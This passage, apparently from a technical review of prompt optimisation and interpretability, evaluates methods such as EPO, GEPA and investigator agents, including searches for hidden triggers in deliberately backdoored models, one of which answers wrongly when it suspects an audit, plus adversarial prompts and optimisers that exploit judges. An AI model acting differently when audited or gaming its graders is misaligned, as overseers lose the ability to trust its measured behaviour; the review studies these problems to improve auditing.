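A weight of 0.1 selects the third prompt, which is partly computer code. A weight of 1 selects the second, which is clumsy but shows that "canine" accounts for much of the effect. A weight of 20, twice the largest that Thompson and colleagues used, selects the first. That prompt is the most natural of the three, but it fails at the task, since some other word is about five times as likely as "dog".

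No single weight suits every target, so their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each with its own weight between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and makes 32 variants of each prompt, changing one token in each variant. For each weight, it then keeps whichever of the 256 variants scores best. The researcher can choose among the final prompts, which range from natural ones with a weak effect on the target to strange ones with a strong effect.

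### What activates a feature?

When $f(t)$ is the activation of a neuron, the search shows what kind of text the neuron responds to. One neuron in Pythia responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". A researcher could also look for such text by running the model on a corpus, but the corpus would have to be very large to contain the misspelling.

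The search is unreliable, however. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on this neuron from different random starting prompts, and the highest activation it reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above about 5 come mainly from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produce lower ones. Someone who ran the search once and got a weak result could easily have concluded that the neuron did something else.

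In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found the same problem with sparse autoencoder features, where parallel searches often ended with very different results. Their method builds its starting prompts word by word and keeps candidates in several groups that don't compete with each other, so one early success can't displace the rest. They report that it consistently beat EPO and two other methods on features of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

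They also point out an advantage over searching a corpus. If all the texts about some topic are in French, the corpus can't show whether a feature responds to the topic or to the language, but an optimiser can write text that has one without the other. Any activation an input search finds is one that some text produces, whereas activation steering generally creates states that no prompt can reproduce exactly, as Mishra and colleagues proved.

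### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared several of these methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the method has to write fluent text that strongly activates a given feature. In another 500, it rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. The last ten use models that researchers trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, and the method has to find the trigger. For the features and stories, Graham and colleagues compared only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Text with higher values is gibberish, and text with very low values often repeats the same word, which is another problem caused by putting too much weight on fluency.

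EPO's prompts activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's in 97% of cases, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. Some descriptions were misleading. One feature responded mostly to the number 1, which its published description had not made clear. Another seemed to respond to recent celebrities, based on the corpus examples, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. A variant of EPO that periodically has a second model rewrite the less important words did better than the original on 60% of features and worse on 37%.

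The story tasks show how an optimiser can reach the target without doing what the researchers wanted. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the task was to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as their verdict. EPO replaced the sentence about the politician's research with a jumble of words that included "shingles" and "fever", which suggest a skin rash. A reader who saw only the score would have thought EPO had made the politician seem reckless.

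Finding hidden triggers was much harder. Three of the models gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password. EPO recovered the password "flower" in 5.1% of attempts but never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If "blooming" alone has no effect on the model, a method that changes one token at a time cannot detect that this token is correct, so the search is no better than guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token passwords and ten billion two-token ones.

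EPO also failed completely on a model that gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues trained a probe to detect the audit trigger, and used the probe's direction as EPO's target instead of the wrong answers. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly nearly every time. The first search had therefore failed because of its target, not because EPO was unable to find prompts that triggered the behaviour. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, though, which a real auditor would not have.

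### Prompts that push against a trait

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to suppress sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong. They computed the direction in the model's activations that separates sycophantic examples from non-sycophantic ones. EPO then searched for eight-token prompts that push the activations away from sycophancy. One version, RESGA, uses the difference between the two sets' average activations as the direction. The other, SAEGA, builds the direction from 20 sparse autoencoder features.

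The model had to choose between two answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic choices, where 50% means no tendency to agree or disagree with the user.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Steering vector | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pryzant and colleagues' optimiser | 54.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 |
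| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in sycophancy from 79.24% to 49.90%, matches the average for Llama and Qwen only. Gemma remained clearly sycophantic. Across all three models and two further traits, RESGA averaged 45.8% and SAEGA 46.4%, against 47.4% for Pryzant and colleagues' optimiser, so the benefit of using the model's internals was small on average. The choice of direction does matter, since searches aimed at a random direction left sycophancy roughly unchanged.

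A model answering at random would also score 50%, and some of the prompts may work in roughly that way. The sycophantic answer in this benchmark is often labelled A, and Saini and colleagues found that some prompts contained the letter "b", which makes the model more likely to answer B. Shuffling the labels would show how much of the improvement came from this. The wording of other prompts doesn't explain how they work. For example, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," brought Llama to about 50%. Starting the search from a sensible instruction produced more natural prompts, but most of these reduced sycophancy slightly less.

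### Sampling plausible prompts

In EPO, the weight on fluency is a matter of choice. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, derive one from probability theory. They ask which prompt $q$ is likely to have come before a given answer $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$$

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that searches return gibberish because they leave out $P(q)$, the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. Multiplying $P(q)$ by $P(a \mid q)$, the probability of the answer after that prompt, and taking logarithms gives $\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(q)$. This is Thompson and colleagues' objective with $\log P(a \mid q)$ as the target and the weight $\lambda$ equal to the number of tokens in the prompt.

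BayesPrompt samples from this distribution instead of looking for its highest point. It starts with a prompt from a reverse model, which is trained on text in reverse order so that it can produce a prompt from an answer. It then proposes small edits that each replace, insert or delete a word or part of a word. When an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, BayesPrompt always accepts the edit if it raises the joint probability of the prompt and answer, and accepts it half the time if it halves that probability. Accepting some edits that lower the probability helps it move on from prompts that no small edit would improve.

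For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was who has the most Wimbledon singles titles. BayesPrompt produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", while GCG without the fluency term produced a string of fragments in several languages. The BayesPrompt question is readable and on the right subject, but it differs from the original. Many questions have the same answer, so the answer alone can't identify which one was asked. Readable prompts could also fail to produce the target answer. For a question about the youngest Formula 1 champion, BayesPrompt produced "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", which seems to have led the model to answer Lewis Hamilton instead of Sebastian Vettel.

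A judge model compared the prompts for 371 answers and rated BayesPrompt's prompt the most plausible for 329 of them. But the three other methods all started from random tokens. When GCG with a fluency term started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer. BayesPrompt also accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits, so much of the readability may come from the starting question rather than the sampling. All the experiments used a model with one billion weights.

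### Running GEPA in reverse

Searches for triggers don't need access to a model's internals. Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's reward, so that prompts scored higher when GPT-5 Mini solved fewer competition mathematics problems. The prompt could include irrelevant information, but it could not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. GEPA searched with AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and returned one prompt for all problems. On AIME-2025, this prompt reduced the pass rate from 76% to 10% of 150 attempts.

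The adversarial prompt mentions that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river in the world, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Both it and the original prompt tell the model to finish with three hash signs and the words "final answer" in angle brackets, a placeholder for the answer. Agrawal and colleagues read the responses and found that, with the adversarial prompt, most ended with the placeholder still unfilled. A grader that looks for a number there will mark the response wrong even if the correct answer appears a line earlier, so the scores alone don't show that the trivia ruined the model's reasoning.

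The 66-point fall is therefore poor evidence of weak reasoning, because the model may have solved many of the problems and then failed to report the result. A designer could check by grading the reasoning above the last line, or by replacing the blank with a filled-in example and rerunning the test. Weak reasoning might take a stronger model to fix, whereas a misread format calls for a clearer sentence in the prompt.

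The reason the model misread the format is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the misreading to the combination of the trivia and the strict format, since the original prompt had the same format and did no such harm. But the search had also changed the instruction from giving the answer "in exactly the format" shown to formatting it "exactly as" shown, which is easier to take literally. Testing the trivia with the old wording, and the new wording without the trivia, would separate the two explanations.

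### Investigator agents

A language model can also be trained to do the searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, trained investigator models to take a written description of a behaviour and write prompts that bring it out. The behaviours included particular false claims and signs of personality disorders. A judge model then read each response and decided whether it showed the behaviour.

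Researchers often test such methods on models with a planted behaviour so they can check the answer. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a choice of tools for examining these models. Some tools only send text and read the replies, while others read or alter the model's activations. The researchers run the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, because a single run provides little evidence.

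An audit also needs a test for false alarms, because without one, an investigator that claimed to find something in every model would look perfect. The models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) include one that answers entirely in French when a particular token appears, and a control that has no hidden behaviour.

### Possible behaviour and common behaviour

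A trigger shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in use. That depends on what the model reads:

$$P_{\text{use}}(b) = \sum_{q} P(b \mid q)\,P_{\text{use}}(q)$$

Here $b$ is the behaviour, $q$ is a context the agent might meet, and $P_{\text{use}}(q)$ is how often the agent meets it. A search looks for one context with a high $P(b \mid q)$, the probability of the behaviour in that context, but reveals very little about $P_{\text{use}}(q)$.

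For example, a search might find a phrase that makes the research agent invent a source in 90% of runs. If users type the phrase in one of every million requests, it causes about one invented source per million requests. If the agent also invents a source in 0.1% of all other requests, for no obvious reason, that adds about 1,000 per million. The search would find the phrase but might miss the much larger problem, because no single prompt stands out.

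Investigator agents can widen this gap, because they may ask for the behaviour more or less directly. One prompt in Li and colleagues' experiments asked the model to continue a text about a speaker who can't let go of possessions. A convincing continuation shows that the model can portray such a person, but not that it would show the trait unprompted. An investigator's success rate therefore measures how well it searches, and can't be used to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

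A fluent trigger can also be rare in real requests. The sentences about honey and dolphins read naturally, but hardly anyone would put them in a prompt for mathematics problems. To estimate the rate of this behaviour, the designer could run the agent on a random sample of real requests and count the invented sources, then look through the logs for contexts that resemble the trigger. A trigger that almost never occurs by accident could still matter if someone has a reason to use it deliberately. The research agent reads web pages that anyone can write, so someone could put the phrase in one of them.

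### When a search finds nothing

ContextBench shows why a failed search is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. The triggers it searched for all existed, but the search missed most of them. Some searches failed because the target did not reward partial progress, and others may have failed because of an unlucky starting point, as with Thompson and colleagues' neuron.

A search may also exclude the trigger from the start. A search over 12-token prompts can't find a trigger that takes a paragraph or builds up over several steps of an agent's run. A strong fluency term steers the search away from strange strings, such as the token that makes a model answer in French. This is sensible if the designer is worried about ordinary users, but not if someone may have planted the trigger.

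How much a failure should reassure the designer depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden trigger. If the search would find 90% of such triggers, a failure lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the search would find only 5% of them, roughly EPO's rate for one-token passwords, the chance falls only from 20% to about 19%.

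The designer can estimate the search's success rate by planting known triggers in copies of the model and running the same search on them. The estimate is more reliable the more closely the planted triggers resemble the real one. A search that reliably finds planted passwords may still miss the trigger for a behaviour that ordinary training produced, especially if that trigger is a broad kind of situation with no fixed wording.

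## Does a readable prompt explain what the model is doing?

Nobody would take "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," as an account of why a model became less sycophantic. A sensible prompt is more tempting. If an optimiser adds "open each page before citing it" to the research agent's prompt and the agent makes fewer bad citations, the natural conclusion is that it now opens the pages. That may be right, but the score doesn't establish it, because a prompt can have any of these four properties without having all the others:

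- A prompt is readable if a person can understand it. OPRO's prompts for the number sequences were readable but not effective, since on average they fitted the data worse than no prompt.
- A prompt is effective if it raises the score on new tasks. AutoPrompt's string for film reviews was effective but not readable.
- A prompt is faithful if the model does what the prompt describes and the score rises for that reason. Suppose a model sometimes drifts into French halfway through a report, and the instruction "write in English" cures it. The instruction is faithful but not portable, because it does nothing for a model that never drifts.
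- A prompt is portable if it also helps other models. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, cite earlier work in which unreadable strings found on one family of models also worked on others. Those strings were portable but not readable.

The easiest prompts to misinterpret are readable and effective but not faithful.

### Prompts with nothing to do with the task

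In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for effective prompts about something other than the task. They had Qwen3.5 27B write system prompts that avoided the task's subject, and a filter rejected any that contained forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. In each of three rounds, they scored 24 candidates on training questions, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations on those. They then used a validation set to choose the final prompt.

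The winning prompt for Qwen3.5 27B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, describes an archivist who burns each question in a brazier "until only one symbol survives the flames". The model solved 92% of the problems with this prompt. It solved 83% both when asked to think step by step and when given a prompt from PromptWizard, an optimiser that is free to describe the task. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

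| Model | Best of seven standard prompts | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The model can't be learning arithmetic from the story about the scroll, but the prompt also includes an instruction to keep words "minimal and heavy", which may be more relevant. Batorski and colleagues capped every answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Most of the standard prompts call for intermediate steps, so a model that follows them may reach the limit before it gives its final answer. If the cap cut off many of these longer answers, the instruction to be brief could account for much of the scroll prompt's gain.

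Two other results fit this explanation. The best single prompt for Qwen3.5 27B across all seven benchmarks, which averaged 73.3%, almost openly tells the model to remove introductions, explanations and conclusions. Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts made mostly of gibberish. With these, the same model scored 55% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54% with the stories and 41% with the best standard prompt. The example in the paper still contains scraps of English such as "No extra text" and "Do not write more".

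But the prompt that the search selected for a harder mathematics benchmark, MATH500, instructs the model to describe the scratch of a quill and the smell of ink, which is not a request for brevity. It still scored 46%, compared with 34% for the best standard prompt, although the undisguised prompt scored higher, at 51%. The obvious check is to raise the cap to several thousand tokens, rerun all the prompts, and count how many answers had been cut off before.

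### When a metaphor carries the instruction

Batorski and colleagues checked that their prompts were unrelated to the tasks by comparing them with task descriptions. The prompts were about as dissimilar to the descriptions as random text was. But this comparison only measures topic, and a text on another topic can still contain an instruction.

One of their prompts, designed to make a model always choose option A, describes a cave where only the first breath makes a visible cloud. It adds that when the model sees a list of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". This is a thinly disguised instruction to choose the first option. With prompts of this kind, OLMo chose A on 74% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compared with 24% when it was told directly to pick the first answer. On GPQA, Qwen3.5 27B chose A 99.7% of the time with such a prompt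 and 57% with gibberish. So the prompt's content mattered for choosing option A, even though gibberish had worked just as well for accuracy.

A metaphor that is clear to a person may have no effect on the model. One prompt designed to produce prime numbers contains a request for an object that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is a fair description of a prime. With prompts like this, between 14% and 15% of each model's answers on GSM8K were prime. The four rates are so similar that they probably reflect how often the correct answer is prime, but the paper gives no rate for models without steering to compare them with. A direct order raised the rate to 66% for Qwen3.5 27B.

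The paper also breaks down a prompt for solving murder mysteries, in which a librarian files one of four catalogue cards. Batorski and colleagues started with only the instruction about the answer format, then added the other components one at a time. The role, the duty and the tone of voice raised accuracy. The sentence that turns the answer options into catalogue cards lowered it, and the list of things not to do produced the largest gain. They conclude that every component matters, but a single sequence of additions can't show that. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 50 mysteries, in which case each mystery would be worth two percentage points.

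### Rules that help without being true

In the examples above, a reader might credit the wrong part of the prompt, but even a reader who identifies the right part can learn something false about the task. Melcer and colleagues examined a particularly successful prompt for Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles that ask whether someone is telling the truth, with yes, no and unknown as the possible answers. The prompt has eight main sections. For each section, the researchers tested the section alone and the prompt with that section removed, five times each.

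One section forbids the answer "unknown". The rule is logically wrong because "unknown" is sometimes correct, but it can raise the score because "unknown" is rarely correct. Suppose that 15 of 100 puzzles have the answer "unknown" and the model gets all of them right. On the other 85, it wrongly answers "unknown" 30 times and is right 55 times, so it scores 70. If the rule stops it from answering "unknown" and it gets 24 of those 30 right, it loses 15 points and gains 24, and the score rises to 79.

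In this case the prompt would be a faithful account of the model's behaviour, since the model stops answering "unknown" and its score rises as a result. It would still be bad advice for solving the puzzles. The rule also shows that the model gives up too often and that the test contains few puzzles where giving up is right.

### Similar behaviour by different routes

Reading a prompt is even less reliable when the words are only a translation of what the model receives. Khashabi and colleagues, whose soft prompts did one task while their nearest words described another, proposed that this "prompt waywardness" holds very generally. For any text $p_d$, they conjecture, there is a soft prompt $\tilde{p}_c$ such that

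$$\big|\ell(\tilde{p}_c) - \ell(p_c^{*})\big| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{proj}(\tilde{p}_c) = p_d$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on test data, $p_c^{*}$ is the best soft prompt for the task, $\Delta$ is a small number, and $\text{proj}$ replaces each vector with its nearest word. In other words, a nearly optimal soft prompt could be made to read as any text of the same length.

For example, if an embedding were a single number, with "good" at 0 and "bad" at 10, the nearest word to every value below 5 would be "good". But the model uses the exact value, and might behave quite differently at 0 and at 4.9. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for such differences. This is a reason to distrust interpretations of a soft prompt that rely on its nearest words. The problem doesn't directly affect GEPA's prompts, because the model receives the same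 words that a person reads.

Melamed and colleagues studied a different mismatch, using GCG, the token-by-token search described earlier, to find strings that made a model continue in nearly the same way as it did after ordinary prompts. They ran the search on 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, and on a small model they trained on children's stories. For the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search returned a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and has "Tom" in the middle.

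A reader would probably guess that "Tom" links the two prompts. Melamed and colleagues deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's output changed, using the KL divergence. In the original sentence, "Tom" scored 7.65, higher than every token except the full stop. In the optimised string, it wasn't among the top three, which were the full stop (16.23), "Bee" (2.75) and "dancers" (0.74). They suggest that the last token has a large influence because the model predicts the next word from there, so the full stop's score may have little to do with its meaning.

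The models also processed the paired prompts differently. A simple classifier could distinguish the optimised strings from the ordinary prompts using only a few activations. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from random ones, so the first classifier apparently wasn't just detecting nonsense. In the instruction-tuned models, the two prompts in a pair led to similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers, and similar ones again at the end.

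Melamed and colleagues set to zero the activations that distinguish optimised strings from ordinary prompts. They expected this to affect the optimised strings more, but in most layers they found no large difference. A classifier can therefore detect an internal difference that does little to explain the output.

These experiments used small models and unreadable prompts, so the results may not apply to two sensible instructions given to a large model. But they show that similar outputs are weak evidence of similar processing. If a hand-written prompt and an optimised one get the same score, the model may still be doing different things with each.

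### Does each model have its own logic?

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, draw a stronger conclusion from readable prompts. They used a simplified version of GEPA to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested the prompts on three other models. The two benchmarks were GPQA and one they call Algebra, in which models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

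| Benchmark and model | Simple prompt | Hand-written chain-of-thought prompt | GEPA's starting prompt | GEPA's final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.11 | 97.22 | 91.67 | 100.00 |
| Algebra, GPT-5.4-mini | 50.00 | 47.22 | 50.00 | 61.11 |
| Algebra, GLM 5 | 91.67 | 97.22 | 91.67 | 94.44 |
| Algebra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.56 | 52.78 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.67 | 91.67 | 88.89 | 94.44 |
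| GPQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 91.67 | 91.67 | 88.89 | 91.67 |
| GPQA, GLM 5 | 91.67 | 86.11 | 88.89 | 91.67 |
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.78 | 83.33 | 80.56 | 80.56 |

The final prompt did best on DeepSeek-V3.2. It did worse than the hand-written chain-of-thought prompt on GLM 5 in Algebra and on Claude in both benchmarks. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often come from heuristics that suit one model and fail on others, which they call "local" logic.

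The differences are too small to support this. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a benchmark of 36 questions, which makes each question worth 2.78 percentage points. DeepSeek's improvement on GPQA, from 91.67% with the hand-written prompts to 94.44%, is a difference of one question. So is each of the three cases where the chain-of-thought prompt beat the optimised one. Rerunning the same prompts could easily reverse any of these results.

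The conclusion also depends on which prompt serves as the baseline. The final prompt did at least as well as GEPA's starting prompt on every model. In Algebra, DeepSeek gained three proofs, GPT-5.4-mini four, GLM 5 one and Claude none. The largest gain was for GPT-5.4-mini, which took no part in the optimisation, although DeepSeek reached 100% and could not have gained more.

The text of the final Algebra prompt doesn't look specific to DeepSeek either. For example, it warns that the Lean command `linarith` fails on complex numbers because they have no order. This fact about mathematics and Lean should be useful to any model that doesn't already know it. The hand-written chain-of-thought prompt contains some of the same advice, including a procedure for theorems that turn out to be false. This overlap may be why the two prompts scored so similarly.

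Pandey and colleagues call their work preliminary and acknowledge that another run of the search could give different results. Models may well have their own heuristics, but these experiments can't distinguish them from chance.

### Why some prompts carry over

In a larger test of portability, part of the original GEPA experiments, Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts they had optimised for Qwen3 8B, without changing them. The table shows how many more points GPT-4.1 Mini scored with these prompts than with the starting prompts.

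| Benchmark | With prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B | With prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +27.67 | +31.00 |
| IFBench | +2.04 | +4.93 |
| HoVer | +8.34 | +5.34 |
| PUPA | +11.48 | +15.90 |
| AIME-2025 | +3.34 | +10.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | +1.11 | +5.93 |
| Average | +9.00 | +12.19 |

The borrowed prompts gave about three quarters of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts. They also beat the prompts that TextGrad, MIPROv2 and Trace had optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. HotpotQA accounts for half of the borrowed prompts' total gain, and without it their average gain would be 5.3 points.

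Some prompts can still be specific to one model. An optimised prompt usually mixes information about the task, which other models can use, with corrections for one model's habits, which they may not need. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt gave so little guidance that almost any model would benefit from the advice to look for missing documents. Pandey and colleagues' search began with a long prompt full of advice about Lean, and DeepSeek was already proving 33 of the 36 theorems, so there was little left to add. GPT-4.1 Mini also kept a smaller share of the gain in mathematics, where a prompt can't supply much missing information, although the two mathematics benchmarks are small and noisy.

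Other studies have found both outcomes:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tried prompts for chess puzzles on models other than the ones they came from. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that most improved its own model, Flash Lite, made five others worse, while the prompt from a model called Jev helped all seven others.
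- *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) took prompts optimised for three vision models and used them on a fourth, Qwen3.5 4B. They beat a TextGrad prompt made for that model by 1.2 to 2.8 points, though a prompt optimised for it with the new method did better still.
- *APO-DD* (2026), which sorts mixed chat messages into separate conversations, reports optimised prompts that consistently helped Qwen3.5 9B but mostly put Gemma 4 12B below its starting score.
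- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between models on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and 90.4% of the answers were the same as before. The prompts therefore affected only about one answer in ten, and can't reveal much about how the models reach the rest.

A prompt can fail on another model for mundane reasons. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to what one model needed. The example shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while the one shortened for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none. Perhaps the cuts removed words that the other models needed but Qwen didn't. Output format can cause similar failures when a prompt is used on a different task. In Batorski and colleagues' tests, OLMo's prompt for multiple-choice medical questions lowered the model's accuracy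 on GSM8K to 14%, presumably because the prompt asked for the letter of an option when the answer was a number.

Success on other models doesn't show that a prompt is faithful either. The rule against answering "unknown" could raise the score of any model that gives that answer too often, as long as "unknown" is still rarely the correct answer in the test.

### How to test whether a prompt is faithful

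Suppose optimisation adds the line "Open each page before citing it" to the research agent's prompt, and the share of reports with a bad citation falls from 30% to 10%. The line may have worked because the agent now opens the pages, or because any mention of citations makes it more careful. The made-up figures below show what further tests might find in each case.

| Version of the agent | Bad reports if opening pages helps | Bad reports if any reminder helps |
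|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30% | 30% |
| With the new line | 10% | 10% |
| With a paraphrase of the line | 11% | 10% |
| Optimised prompt with the line deleted | 29% | 30% |
| With the rule reversed: "Cite from the search results without opening pages" | 45% | 12% |
| With the new line, but the tool for opening pages switched off | 31% | 12% |

Paraphrasing the line shows whether the effect depends on its meaning or its exact words. It is best to try several versions, because even "Let's think step by step" lost much of its benefit in one longer version. Deleting the line shows whether it contributes anything, subject to the earlier caveat about redundant instructions. Deletion would expose padding like the memorised answers in the deep-research prompt, and might catch an innocent-looking line that survived sanitisation, like the one about a grading script. But in this example neither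 test shows which of the two explanations is right.

Reversing the rule does separate them. If the agent improves almost as much when told not to open pages, opening them can't be what helps. The designer should also check the tool logs, because the agent may ignore a reversed rule that seems foolish. Switching off the tool is a more direct test, since it removes only the action that supposedly matters and leaves the prompt unchanged. For failure rates of 30% and 10%, the formula in the section on debugging gives about 60 runs per version, so these tests are practical.

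The designer can also repeat the whole search with different random seeds. Hu and colleagues provide a useful check of this method because they knew the right answer. When they generated data with an instruction to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO recovered it in all five searches, whereas it had failed in all 20 on the animal data. Repeated searches can thus be reliable, but only when the model that writes the prompts can detect the pattern.

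Searches may also agree because they share instructions. Five of Batorski and colleagues' searches on the murder mysteries produced prompts with the same seven components, including a role, a tone of voice and an output format. But the researchers had told the generator to vary personas and tone, and to include a rule about the final line. Agreement would be more convincing if the designer also varied these instructions between searches.

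Testing the prompt on other models helps show whether it gives information about the task or corrects a problem specific to one model. If "open each page before citing it" helps every agent that relies on snippets and does nothing for agents that already open pages, that supports the faithful reading. Averaging the results over all agents would hide this pattern.

The most demanding test is to predict what the agent will do on new cases. If the agent improves because it opens pages, it should improve mainly on questions where the search snippet leaves out an important qualification, and change little where the snippet is complete. The designer can sort new questions into these two groups before running the agent. People who have read the prompt could also predict which pages the agent will open and which claims it will get wrong, and the designer could compare their predictions with those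 of people who have seen only the agent's past results. If reading the prompt doesn't improve people's predictions, the prompt explains little about the agent, even if it improves the agent's performance.

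## How much of a measured gain is overfitting to the evaluation?

A prompt can describe accurately what an agent does and still be worth less than its score suggests. An optimiser keeps whichever prompt scores best, so the winner's score tends to flatter it. GEPA and SkillOpt both assume that gains on the tasks used for selection are informative about unseen tasks, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* points out. The assumption can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different test:

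| Cause of the inflated gain | How it might look in the research agent | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | The prompt lists answers to the training questions | Questions on topics the optimiser never saw |
| Lucky selection | The winning prompt happened to suit the validation questions | Any fresh questions |
| Exploiting the judge | Reports look better sourced to the judge but are not | Another judge, or people who open the cited pages |
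| Narrow rules | Advice that suits news questions fails on medical ones | Tasks of a different kind |

The usual test for overfitting is to score the optimised prompt on new questions of the same kind. This test can't reveal whether the prompt is exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the new questions.

### A search with 500 test tasks

Lumer and colleagues used GEPA on an agent much like the hypothetical research agent. An orchestrator plans the work and delegates to a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles. Both ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was the reflector. The reward for a report was

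$$R = a\,(0.25\,l + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,s + 0.15\,n)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms are the share of cited links that work ($l$), the share of citations whose page is relevant ($r$), the share whose page supports the specific claim ($s$), and a score for correct numbering ($n$). Judge models determine $r$ and $s$, and $a$ when a simple text match is inconclusive. A report with the right answer, working links, 90% relevant pages, 60% support and perfect numbering would score 0.85, or 0 if the answer were wrong.

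The experiment used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, with no topic appearing in more than one set. With a budget of 240 rollouts, GEPA produced six new candidates. The best one raised the validation reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, it raised the reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The improvement was real, but the validation gain was about 2.6 times as large as the test gain.

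Two more searches with different random seeds also produced real but exaggerated gains:

| Search | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 |

### Did the memorised answers help?

In the winning prompt from the first search, memorised answers, such as the date of a central bank's policy, took up 52% of the orchestrator's instructions and 39% of the researcher's. They appeared as training questions with their answers and source links.

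These answers are very unlikely to explain the inflated validation gain, because they would have been useless on the validation questions, which were on different topics from the training questions.

Lumer and colleagues also checked whether the memorised answers helped on the training questions. The winning prompt beat the original by 0.090 on those 24 questions, about the same as its gain on new topics. The gain was 0.089 on topics with memorised answers and 0.090 on the rest. Some of the memorised answers didn't match the dataset's answers.

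This is weaker evidence about memorisation in general. The agent answered 22 of the 24 training questions correctly (about 92%) with either prompt, so adding the answers to the prompt could have corrected at most two. Memorising answers should help more when a model often gets them wrong.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) suggests that most of a measured gain can depend on the optimiser seeing the test cases. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether courtroom statements were hearsay, and initially classified 44 of 64 test statements correctly (68.8%). It reached 73.4% after optimisation without access to the test statements, and 95.3% when the optimiser received those statements as feedback. This was a single diagnostic run, and the optimiser may have written rules that fitted the test statements instead of copying answers.

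### How selection exaggerates the winner

A prompt's validation score varies by chance, depending on which tasks are in the validation set and how each rollout goes. Prompts whose scores were raised by chance are more likely to be selected.

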